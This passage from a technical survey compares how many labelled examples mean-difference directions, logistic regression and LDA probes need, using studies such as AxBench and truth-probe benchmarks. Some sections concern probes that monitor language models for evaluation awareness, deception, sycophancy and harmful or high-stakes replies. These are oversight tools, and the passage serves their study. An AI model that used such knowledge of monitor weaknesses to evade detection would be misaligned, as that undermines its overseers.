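|---|---|---|
| Questions from the benchmark itself | 280 | 0.829 |
| Direct questions about being evaluated | 203 | 0.816 |
| Simple true-or-false statements | 612 | 0.795 |
| Textbook reasoning questions against real user requests | 538 | 0.794 |

The weakest of the six directions scored 0.642. The direction in the third row was built from true-or-false statements that have nothing to do with evaluations, yet it scored within about 0.02 of the direction built from questions written for the purpose. The same was true of Anthropic's factual questions. A high AUROC on one test set is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept its training examples describe.

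These scores are also somewhat inflated. For each training set, Nguyen and colleagues computed a direction at all 80 layers and kept the layer with the best AUROC on the same benchmark they used for the reported scores. The benchmark's labelled prompts therefore also count as training examples under the rule in the first section.

### Ten examples from each of 41 datasets

The examples behind each of these directions came from a narrow source. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of drawing examples from many sources. They measured accuracy at detecting whether an answer is factually correct, where guessing gives 50%.

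The first experiment used training examples only from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for testing whether models answer truthfully. The mean-difference direction classified 77.1% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly, but only 50.7% of examples from eight other datasets. A logistic-regression probe's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 54.4%, because both methods had learned something specific to TruthfulQA.

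Next they trained on 41 pooled datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds. With up to 800 training examples from each dataset, the mean difference averaged 70.5% accuracy and logistic regression 69.2%. Asking the model whether the answer was correct, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 64.8%. Accuracy was comparable when they cut the training data to as few as 10 examples per dataset.

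Ten examples from each of the 41 datasets still make 410 training examples, and the study used many more labels to set up the probes. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, rather than the activation of a whole layer. Liu and colleagues chose among the model's 1,024 heads with 100 validation examples from each dataset, or 4,100 in total, and tuned two more settings on further labelled examples. The result is good evidence that 410 examples can determine the direction, but only once these choices are made.

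Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of linear probes, which need little data. The spread of the sources offers another explanation. Suppose that in dataset $k$ the difference between correct and incorrect answers is $\delta + b_k$, where $\delta$ is common to all datasets and $b_k$ is peculiar to one. If the $b_k$ vary independently with covariance $B$, then averaging over $K$ datasets with $n$ examples each, half of them positive, leaves an error in the direction with covariance

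$$\frac{B}{K} + \frac{4\Sigma}{nK}$$

Going from 10 to 800 examples per dataset makes the term with $\Sigma$ eighty times smaller but does not change the term with $B$. If the peculiarities of the datasets cause most of the error, adding datasets helps but adding examples from the same datasets hardly does. This explanation fits another of the paper's experiments, in which accuracy generally rose as the number of training tasks grew from one to 14. It also implies that the finding would not carry over to ten examples from a single source.

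Adding examples from the test datasets barely changed the result for the mean difference, which reached 71.6%, but raised logistic regression to 79.1%. The mean difference seems to have been near its plateau already. Part of its shortfall may come from the threshold, because Liu and colleagues counted every score above zero as correct, and mean-difference scores are not centred at zero. On unfamiliar tasks, the mean difference did better than logistic regression in two other models as well, scoring 77.1% against 72.2% in Mistral-7B and 73.9% against 72.6% in Llama 2 13B.

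### 144 examples for each of 500 concepts

Results for truthfulness or evaluation awareness may not generalize to other concepts. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods on 500 concepts, each a short description such as references to JSON objects (a data format) in programming. The descriptions are labels that another language model wrote for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labeled examples to rewrite each activation as a few active features out of many.

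For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering varied instructions in a way that included the concept. The model under study wrote the 72 negative examples by answering other instructions, and every concept shared the same negatives. The test set had about 72 more texts per concept, including some hard negatives in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

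Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average AUROC over the 500 concepts for six of their methods. The last two columns give F1, averaged here over the four layers.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average AUROC | F1, half positive | F1, 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
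| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Prompt | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

On average, the mean difference, the trained probe and ReFT-r1 (a method the paper introduces) did not differ significantly, but results varied by layer. In the larger model, the mean difference scored 0.022 higher than the trained probe at layer 20 and 0.021 lower at layer 31. The mean-difference direction averages over all the tokens of the 144 texts, so it uses far more than 144 activations, although tokens from the same text are similar and add less information than tokens from separate texts would.

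F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of positives that a detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged texts that are positive, so it is low if either one is low. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how rare the positives are. Wu and colleagues computed it first with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and then with 3,600 additional negatives, so that about 1% of the texts were positive. At 1%, small differences in the share of negatives flagged change F1 a lot. A detector that catches 90% of the positives has an F1 of 0.75 if it flags 0.5% of the negatives, and of 0.46 if it flags 2%.

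The mean difference fell from 0.92 to 0.75, and the prompt fell from 0.87 to 0.48, which is below the score of a classifier that only counts words. One likely reason is the prompt's coarse 0-to-2 scale. A builder who wants fewer false alarms must raise the prompt's threshold by a whole step, whereas a dot product allows a threshold anywhere. All the F1 figures use the threshold that maximises F1, which a builder would need labelled texts to find.

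### How hard is the AxBench test?

The word-count classifier, trained on the same 144 texts without any activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914, so most of what the mean difference achieves on AxBench is possible without looking inside a model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the list of concepts leans towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas. Deception, for example, has no characteristic vocabulary, so a score of 0.94 on AxBench is a poor guide to how well 144 examples would work for detecting it.

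Every trained method may also benefit from how the texts were made. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and a Gemma model wrote the negatives, so a direction can separate the training classes partly by which model wrote them. This also works on the ordinary negatives in the test set, which come from Gemma too, but not on the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini wrote.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides the activation space into regions without using labels, then uses a concept's training texts only to pick one region as the detector. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this detector scored within 0.009 of the 0.946 that the mean difference and the trained probe both reach.

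### From 144 examples down to none

AxBench's one learning curve is for ReFT-r1, not the mean difference. Both methods score a token by its dot product with a single direction, but ReFT-r1 finds its direction by optimisation. During training, it adds the direction to the model's activations in proportion to the highest token scores in the text, then adjusts the direction to make the model more likely to produce the positive example. A penalty pushes the scores of the other tokens towards zero. The direction therefore has to work both for detecting the concept and for making the model express it.

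Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on 6, 12, 24, 48, 72, 96, 120 and 144 examples, half of them positive, for ten concepts and with three random seeds. In the earlier layers, performance rose with more data and then levelled off, but the trend was less clear for detection in Gemma-2-9B. These results don't show how mean-difference directions improve with more examples, because ReFT-r1 learns from the model's predictions as well as the labels, and its error need not shrink the way an average's does.

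Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, come closer to testing the mean difference itself on a small sample. They had an AI agent write 25 short sentences, as contrastive pairs, for each concept in a ten-concept subset of AxBench. They computed a mean-difference direction from these sentences at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B and scored each test text by its highest-scoring token. The average AUROC was 0.892, compared with 0.921 for the mean difference with 144 examples at the same layer in AxBench. The two figures cover different sets of concepts and combine tokens differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much AUROC drops with fewer examples.

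Here the same agent wrote both classes, so authorship could not serve as a shortcut in training. When the test included only the hard negatives, the AUROC fell to 0.856. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, did almost as well on the full test (0.877) but fell to 0.756 on the hard negatives. The test has only 48 hard negatives across the ten concepts, so both AUROCs on them are imprecise.

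A direction can also come from a description alone. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to predict a concept's direction from its description. For 500 concepts held out of the fine-tuning, the predicted directions had an average AUROC of 0.945 at layer 20 of the smaller model and 0.965 at layer 20 of the larger one. Directions trained on 144 examples of each concept scored 0.965 and 0.966.

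Building such a direction requires no labelled examples of the new concept, but it does require labelled examples of thousands of other concepts. Many of these closely resemble the test concepts because they all come from the same kind of list, which includes, for example, one concept for error messages from system calls and file operations and another for error messages from servers and networks. The method may work largely by interpolating between similar concepts, in which case it would do worse on a concept unlike any in the list. Wu and colleagues report that it works better for descriptions in English than in other languages.

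They also learned a linear map, plus a constant, from the directions of one Gemma model to those of the other, again leaving out the 500 test concepts. Directions mapped from the smaller model to the larger one scored 0.974, slightly above those trained in the larger model. Directions mapped from the larger model to the smaller one scored 0.954, against 0.965 for those trained in the smaller model. A developer with a large library of detectors for one model might therefore need few new labels to move it to another, although the two models here belong to the same family.

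### How much does the result depend on which examples you draw?

Two people who each collect ten pairs of examples for the same concept will get different directions. They care about how much their detectors differ, but few studies vary the number of pairs used to compute a mean-difference direction. These studies measure the direction or its effect on the model's behaviour, not the detector's AUROC.

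The most direct evidence is Braun's comparison, described in the previous section, of small subsets with the full 500 pairs. He drew 25 random subsets of each size and found that behaviours that were easier to steer reached a stable direction with fewer pairs. In high dimensions, if two directions built from separate examples each have a cosine of $c$ with the true direction, they have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other. For most of the behaviours, two people using 100 separate pairs each would therefore get directions with a cosine of about 0.8 or higher. With ten pairs each, the previous section's estimate of a 0.5 cosine with the true direction implies a cosine of only about 0.25 between the two.

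Braun also built directions from seven styles of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The seven styles gave different directions for the same behaviour, but these steered the model about equally well, and behaviours that responded well to the direction from one style tended to respond well to the others.

Other studies also find that directions become steadier with more examples. Experiments on four kinds of data in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* support the paper's formula for the variance of a direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of contrastive examples and found that directions built from larger sets steered better, even though the measured distance between positives and negatives shrank. That shrinkage is expected because the measured distance includes sampling error,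 which falls as examples are added.

The theory also implies that AUROC should vary little between draws of examples. In the worked example with a gap of $6\sigma$ and five texts per class, the average AUROC is about 0.75 and its standard deviation between draws is about 0.02, because the errors are spread over 3,584 dimensions. Half of all draws would give an AUROC between about 0.73 and 0.76.

This changes if the activations have one more axis, unrelated to the concept, with a standard deviation of $10\sigma$. The axis holds less than 3% of the total variance, but the direction's weight on it depends on one random number, and when that number is large, the axis dominates the detector's scores. Half of all builders would then get an AUROC between roughly 0.62 and 0.72, with a quarter above that range and a quarter below. Some language models have one or two axes that hold more than half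 of the variance, so real detectors built from ten texts could vary more than this.

Measuring how much AUROC varies between draws of examples requires a larger test set than AxBench provides for each concept. With 36 positives and 36 negatives, an AUROC near 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is more than the whole spread between draws in the worked example without the noisy axis. Averaging over 500 concepts makes this error negligible in AxBench's overall comparison, but someone building a detector for one concept would need about 650 labelled test texts to reduce it to 0.01.

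## When do trained probes overtake the mean difference?

On AxBench, with 144 examples per concept, the mean difference and a trained probe had almost the same average AUROC. With more data, the probe should outperform the mean difference. The mean difference ignores how activations vary within a class, which limits its performance even with many examples. A trained probe can exceed that limit, but it has to learn the variation from labelled examples, and with few of them a poor estimate can make it perform worse than the mean difference.

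### Why the mean difference levels off

Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently within each class. On average, the positives exceed the negatives by 2 on the first number and by 1 on the second, so $\delta = (2, 1)$. The first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 0.5, so $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 0.25)$. The second number separates the classes better, because its gap is two standard deviations and the first number's gap is one. The mean-difference direction still gives the first number twice the weight, because its weights depend only on the gaps.

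With unlimited examples, positives score 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 higher than negatives on average, and the scores within a class have variance 2² × 4 + 1² × 0.25 = 16.25. The AUROC is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{32.5})$, or 0.81. A detector that ignored the first number would reach 0.92.

Whitening divides each weight by the variance of the number it multiplies, which gives the direction (0.5, 4). The gap between the average scores is still 5, but the variance of the scores falls to 0.5² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 5. The AUROC rises to $\Phi(5/\sqrt{10})$, or 0.94.

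The same step works for any covariance matrix. The AUROC of a direction depends on the ratio $w\cdot\delta/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. Writing $u = \Sigma^{1/2}w$ turns this ratio into the dot product of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$ with a vector of length 1 that points along $u$. The dot product is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so the best direction and its AUROC are

$$w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad \text{AUROC}(w^*) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\right)$$

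Statisticians call the classifier that uses this direction linear discriminant analysis, or LDA. The whitened version of mass-mean probing in Marks and Tegmark uses it too. The LDA direction points the same way as the mean difference only when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. This happens if the gap lies along a single principal axis, or if all the axes that carry the gap have equal variance. The worked example two sections ago had a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every dimension, so no other direction could have beaten the mean difference there.

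The mean difference also falls short because it ignores correlations between numbers. Suppose the classes differ by one standard deviation on a first number and not at all on a second, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. For example, the second number might track text length, which also affects the first. The mean difference gives the second number no weight and reaches an AUROC of 0.76. The best direction is (1, −0.8), which subtracts much of the shared noise and reaches 0.88. The trained probe in the first section also gave a negative weight to a number that was higher on average in the positives.

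*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) plots Llama-3.1-8B's activations along directions meant to predict which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. The mean difference, the whitened mean difference and logistic regression all separated the two outcomes. Scores along the mean difference also varied with the largest remaining source of variation in the activations, while scores along the other two directions did not. Each method's plot uses a different layer, so the choice of layer may explain part of this difference.

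### Why whitening needs more examples

For Gemma-2-9B, a mean-difference direction has 3,584 weights to estimate, while the covariance matrix has about 6.4 million distinct entries. With fewer training texts than dimensions, the texts do not vary along some directions, so the measured covariance has no inverse. With slightly more texts the inverse exists, but by chance many directions look much less noisy than they are, and whitening gives those directions very large weights.

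When the number of examples per class, $m$, is more than half the number of dimensions, $d$, a standard approximation for LDA is

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2\sqrt{1 - d/(2m)}}{\sqrt{2\left(D^2 + 2d/m\right)}}\right), \qquad D^2 = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The square root in the numerator accounts for the error from estimating the covariance, and $2d/m$ for the error from estimating the means. Both errors disappear as $m$ grows.

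Extending the two-number example to 3,584 dimensions shows where the curves cross. Half the dimensions have variance 4 and half have variance 0.25, and the gap in each dimension is smaller so that the plateaus stay at 0.81 and 0.94. The middle column of the table shows a compromise that divides each weight by the variance of its own dimension and ignores correlations.

| Examples of each class | Mean difference | Variances only | Full whitening |
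|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | impossible |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.79 | impossible |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 50,000 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Full whitening overtakes the mean difference at about 2,200 examples of each class. Both formulas depend on $m$ only through $d/m$, so in a model with activations half as wide, the crossover would take half as many examples. The compromise does best at every size because 3,584 variances are easy to estimate and the activation coordinates in this example are uncorrelated. Where correlations matter, its plateau is lower than full whitening's.

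Bickel and Levina (2004) analysed this trade-off in *Some Theory for Fisher's Linear Discriminant Function*. They proved that, as the ratio of dimensions to examples grows without limit, the worst-case error of LDA built on the measured covariance approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The worst-case error of the rule that ignores correlations stays below 50%, by a margin that depends on how strong the correlations are. This assumes there are enough examples to estimate the means, and Fan and Fan later studied the difficulty of estimating them.

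Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, meaning that it models each class and derives the boundary from those models. It treats the dimensions as if they varied independently within a class. Logistic regression is discriminative and fits the boundary directly. With unlimited examples, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, but the number of examples it needs to get close to its accuracy limit grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For naive Bayes, that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. In their experiments, naive Bayes often led with few examples, and logistic regression caught up or passed it with more.

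This result carries over only partly, for two reasons. Naive Bayes divides by variances, so it corresponds to the middle column of the table, not to the mean difference. The logarithm also depends on each added dimension contributing more evidence. In the table, the total evidence stays fixed regardless of the number of dimensions, so even the variances-only rule needs examples in proportion to that number.

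Logistic regression also uses its examples less efficiently than LDA, at least when the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) restates Efron's 1975 theorem, which compares how far each method's error is above the lowest possible error when examples are plentiful. LDA's error is closer to the minimum, and its advantage generally grows as the classes get further apart or one class becomes rarer. A text far on the correct side of the boundary has almost no effect on a logistic-regression fit, but it counts fully towards the averages and covariance in LDA. The theorem keeps the number of dimensions fixed as the number of examples grows, so it does not apply to a probe with ten texts and thousands of dimensions.

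### Regularisation connects the two methods

With fewer texts than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many probes then fit the training data perfectly, and the choice among them depends on the regularisation.

In the logistic-regression loss from the first section, a very large penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to zero, so every text gets a probability near one half when the classes are balanced. The gradient of the first term of the loss is then $-\tfrac{1}{4}\hat\delta$, where $\hat\delta$ is the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives. The gradient of the penalty is $2\lambda w$. At the minimum the two cancel, which gives

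$$w \approx \frac{\hat\delta}{8\lambda}$$

This is the mean-difference direction with a different length, and length does not affect AUROC. The result also holds for unbalanced classes if the penalty does not apply to the constant $b$.

With a somewhat weaker penalty, the next term in the expansion matters, and the direction becomes

$$w \propto \left(\hat\Sigma + \kappa I\right)^{-1}\hat\delta, \qquad \kappa = 8\lambda$$

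Adding $\kappa$ to every variance makes the axes look more alike than they are. In the two-number example with unlimited data, the plateau is 0.94 at $\kappa = 0$, 0.90 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.84 at $\kappa = 4$, and it falls towards 0.81 as $\kappa$ grows. The probe's direction therefore moves from the whitened direction at $\kappa = 0$ towards the mean difference as $\kappa$ increases. The expansion fails when the penalty is so weak that the scores become large. On separable data, the probe then moves towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. For the six texts about medical advice, the direction changes from (2, 1) under a heavy penalty to (3, −1) as the penalty vanishes.

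There is no single number of examples at which logistic regression overtakes the mean difference. Logistic regression would never do noticeably worse if the builder could always choose the best penalty, because the mean difference is one of the options, but it could do much worse with a weak penalty fixed in advance until there are thousands of examples. Choosing the penalty well takes extra labelled examples, although for LDA, Ledoit and Wolf's formula sets the amount of shrinkage from the training activations alone. In simulations in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025), LDA with this shrinkage beat classical LDA by a margin that grew with the number of dimensions per example.

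Software conventions also affect where a probe falls on the scale. The scikit-learn library sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so the same setting becomes a weaker penalty as examples are added. Rescaling the activations matters too. Bajwa and Poesio normalise every number in the activation to unit variance before fitting logistic regression. Under a heavy penalty, a probe fitted this way would approach the mean difference of the rescaled activations, which is nearly the variances-only rule.

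*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) varied the penalty for a logistic-regression probe trained on up to 900 examples. Test AUROC was stable for penalties from 10 to 10,000 on scikit-learn's scale, was close to its best at 10,000, and declined modestly at 1 and at 100,000. With 900 examples, a penalty of 10,000 corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 44. If each number in the activation has a variance of around 1, this penalty outweighs the variance along all but the noisiest principal axes, and the probe is close to a mean difference that discounts those few axes. If the activations are much larger, 44 is a light penalty. The good result at 10,000 is therefore not evidence that the mean difference itself would have done well.

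Whitening needs many texts, but not all of them need labels. The covariance of an unlabelled mixture of both classes equals $\Sigma$ plus a multiple of $\delta\delta^\top$, and inverting this sum gives the same direction as inverting $\Sigma$. With enough unlabelled texts of the same kind, a builder could estimate the covariance almost exactly and use the scarce labels only for $\hat\delta$. In the example above, full whitening would then reach the AUROC in the middle column of the table, which is 0.79 at 500 examples of each class, compared with 0.62 for the mean difference.

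### Comparisons on the same examples

Marks and Tegmark presented the mean difference as a simple method that better identifies the direction of truth in a model's activations. Part of their evidence was that moving activations along the mean difference changed the model's own true-or-false judgements more than moving them along other probes' directions did. But according to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, the mean difference classified statements less accurately than logistic regression in Llama-2-7B and about equally well in the 13B and 70B models.

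*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) has the most controlled comparison. It compared the mean difference with logistic regression and LDA on 17 concepts in each of six small models, for 102 combinations. All three methods used the same 400 training texts and 100 test texts, at the same layer. Both members of a contrastive pair always went into the same set, so that a trained probe couldn't classify a test text correctly just because it had seen a near-identical text in training.

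| | Mean difference | Logistic regression | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Gain in the 54 combinations where the mean difference reached 0.99 | – | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| Gain in the 22 combinations where it fell below 0.95 | – | +0.119 | +0.117 |

The median gain from logistic regression was only 0.008 because more than three quarters of the total gain came from the 22 hard combinations. These mostly involved deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. For the last three, logistic regression did at least as well as its average, so the activations contained the information and the mean difference failed to capture it. We would expect this if the mean difference had a low plateau, but results at a single size of 400 examples cannot rule out sampling error.

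The deception results are harder to interpret. Logistic regression averaged 0.976 but never reached a perfect score in the six models, while the mean difference averaged 0.880. Henry suspects the labels are the problem. When people checked a sample of the pairs, they judged only about 63% of the ratings valid for deception, because the negatives often expressed the opposite of the concept instead of its absence. The causation pairs had the same problem, but logistic regression still separated them well. A high score on such pairs shows that a probe can tell deception from its opposite, which may not help it tell deception from ordinary text.

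LDA did well even though the theory seems to predict otherwise when there are far fewer texts (400) than dimensions (2,048 to 2,560 in these models). This is probably because a few principal axes hold much of the variance. A few hundred texts are enough to identify those axes, and discounting them gives most of the benefit of whitening. The table for 3,584 dimensions assumed instead that noise was spread over thousands of axes. The test texts also came from the same sources as the training texts, so whatever the probes learned about variation in the training set also held in the test set.

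Henry also found a model family in which the mean difference itself needs far more data. In gemma-2-2b, directions computed from separate halves of the pairs had an average cosine of 0.76, compared with 0.97 across seven models from other families. A companion study fitted the cosine between two directions built from $n$ pairs each as $1/(1 + c/n)$, the same form as the squared cosine between one such direction and the true direction. The median $c$ was about 49 for gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2, so a cosine of 0.95 takes roughly 930 pairs in gemma-2-2b and 60 in GPT-2.

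The difference arises because Gemma-2 spreads the contrast within each pair over more axes. But a probe trained on one half of the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999, so a model can represent a concept well even when its mean-difference direction is unstable.

### When new texts vary differently

Whitening helps only if the new texts vary in the same way as the training texts. In the two-number example, the whitened direction relies heavily on the second number, whose variance is 0.25. Suppose this variance is low only because all the training texts have the same format, and it rises to 4 among new texts. The whitened direction's AUROC then falls from 0.94 to 0.67, while the mean difference's AUROC falls only from 0.81 to 0.79.

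The measurements in *How well do truth probes generalise?* fit this pattern. Its author trained about 1,500 truth probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, with 400 training questions for most probes. LDA did better than the mean difference on new questions from the same dataset, but worse on other datasets, where it was the only method that stood out as weak. The probe with the best average on other datasets was a mean-difference direction trained on a collection of topic-classification questions. A researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth* commented that they had found the same thing. However, the methods other than LDA differed little when averaged across all training datasets and layers, so this is better evidence against unregularised whitening than for the mean difference over logistic regression.

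Bajwa and Poesio compared the mean difference with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and drew their conclusions mainly from test sets unlike the training data. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations, while the mean difference was better at detecting sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim.

The number of training examples does not explain this order. The deception probes had the fewest, about 245 pairs, and the sycophancy probes had 1,368 examples of each class. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data. The sycophancy probes were trained on subjects such as cities and translations but tested on arithmetic, and such a shift can hurt a probe that fits its training texts closely.

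### Learning curves for one method at a time

A direct answer would need learning curves for both methods on the same tasks, and each existing study provides only part of this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, cover the most tasks, with 113 yes-or-no datasets and 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, mostly on Gemma-2-9B. They tested whether features from sparse autoencoders help when five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, are already available. For each dataset and size, they used cross-validation or held-out training examples to pick the best method, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Adding the probes gave no average gain at any size.

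The study has no mean-difference baseline. Its ten penalty strengths for logistic regression span ten orders of magnitude, so the heaviest may have given directions close to the mean difference, but the study does not report how often its selection procedure chose those penalties. At the largest training size, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other method. The appendix shows that the procedure usually chose an autoencoder probe at the smallest sizes. This is not evidence that autoencoder probes are better there, because many methods had a perfect validation score and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the autoencoders.

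Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trace much longer curves, from 32 to a million labels, but for two trained probes. One is a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, and the other uses every token at every layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the first has 3,584 weights and the second about 100,000. The smaller probe approaches its plateau with fewer labels, and the larger one overtakes it when labels are plentiful. Theory predicts the same pattern for the mean difference and logistic regression, with logistic regression as the more complex method.

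Wu and Wei also explain that a crossing is hard to see on publicly available safety datasets because a probe is already near the ceiling with 32 labels on some, while others run out of labels before performance levels off. Wu and Wei built six datasets of closely matched pairs to avoid both problems. According to their overview of earlier probe studies, the study on mass-mean probing compares model sizes and types of probe but does not vary the number of labels.

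Henry refit the mean difference on 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 pairs. It beat a method that takes the main axis of the within-pair differences by about 0.007 on average, and the gap did not shrink with more pairs. He did not refit logistic regression or LDA at those sizes. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who studied the smallest numbers of positives, used the cosine rule described in the first section and left the mean difference and LDA to future work. An experiment comparing trained probes with the mean difference at different training sizes would also have to control how widely the examples cover the concept, which is the main influence on how much training data a probe needs, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

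### How many test examples separate two close methods?

Even with both curves, the gap between them would be hard to measure near the crossing, where it is small. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, studied how many test examples such comparisons need. They run both probes on the same texts and apply McNemar's test, which uses only the texts that exactly one probe classifies correctly. They call a test set large enough if the test gives a significant result at least 80% of the time.

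Zhu and colleagues' probes read sentence representations from older language models such as BERT. When they damaged BERT by training it briefly on scrambled text, accuracy at detecting swapped words fell by about 13 percentage points, and 256 test examples were enough to detect the drop. The gap between BERT and the older GloVe word vectors at identifying a sentence's tense was mostly three to five points, and detecting it took 4,096 test examples. The gap between logistic regression and a small neural network on the swapped-words task was about one or two points, and more than 16,000 test examples were not enough to detect it. They conclude that the two classifiers may not really differ on that task.

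If exactly one of the two methods is right on a share $q$ of the texts, and their accuracies differ by $g$, McNemar's test needs roughly $8q/g^2$ examples to reach that 80% standard. When $q$ is 10%, detecting a five-point gap takes about 320 examples and detecting a one-point gap takes about 8,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed if $q$ stays the same.

With 50 positive and 50 negative test texts, an AUROC of 0.965 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gain of 0.008 on a single concept in a single model could easily be noise. The average gain over Henry's 102 combinations is much more reliable. The gain of about 0.12 on the hard concepts is several times the standard error, so a hundred test texts would usually be enough to detect it.

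The counting rule in the first section includes the labelled texts used to compare methods, so a builder who uses several thousand of them to find out which method is a point better has used several thousand examples to build one detector. It usually makes more sense to train a regularised probe on most of those texts. A builder with only a hundred or two to spare can still check whether the concept is one of the hard ones, where the mean difference misses information that a trained probe finds.

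## What decides how many examples a trained probe needs?

The same sort of probe, trained on the same model, can need very different numbers of examples for different concepts. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Ankush Checkervarty traced learning curves for three concepts and found that one needed about seven times as many examples as the other two. Most of the difference came from whether training on one kind of conversation helped the probe on the other kinds. The study covers only trained probes, so it doesn't show how many examples they need to overtake the mean difference.

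### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

A developer might want to monitor all three concepts. A high-stakes probe detects situations where a lot could go wrong. A harmful probe detects replies that could hurt someone who followed them. An instruction probe detects whether the reply did what the user asked.

Each concept has several test sets, each with one kind of conversation. The four high-stakes sets are chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor-patient dialogues, and records of an assistant calling software tools. Harmful also has four sets. The six instruction sets each contain a different kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering an earlier question instead of the latest one. Together the 14 sets have 6,462 conversations, half of them positive.

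Checkervarty generated the training data with four language models: Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each model received two prompts. The general prompt contained a definition of the concept and one example, and the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty then trained probes on 10 to 590 of the generated conversations, half of them positive, usually with eight random draws at each size.

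The probe scores every token with a linear map, then averages the scores with more weight on the high ones. Most of the results use activations from Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT. The table gives the AUROC for the detailed prompt, averaged over the four generators and the concept's test sets.

| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
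| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

A linear probe can detect the instruction concept. Probes trained on real texts from the same sources as the test sets reached about 0.98 for all three concepts.

Checkervarty calls a curve saturated at the smallest size after which no doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 AUROC. High-stakes curves saturate at 110 to 170 examples and harmful curves at 110 to 350. For instruction, two of the four generators' curves saturate at 350 and the other two are still rising at 590. The concepts came in the same order in three smaller models, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although instruction was barely learnable in the smallest.

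These sizes leave out the labelled texts used to decide when to stop training each probe. Those texts were a separate set of real conversations from the same sources as the test sets: 1,908 for high-stakes, 290 for harmful and 404 for instruction. They count as examples under the counting rule in the first section. Someone with only 80 generated conversations could not have stopped training at the same point. The extra data probably doesn't explain the gap between concepts, since harmful had the least of it and still levelled off early.

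### The half-gain size

A saturation point is a rough measure, because with eight draws it can move by a whole step in the list of sizes. Checkervarty therefore fitted a smooth curve to each test set's results:

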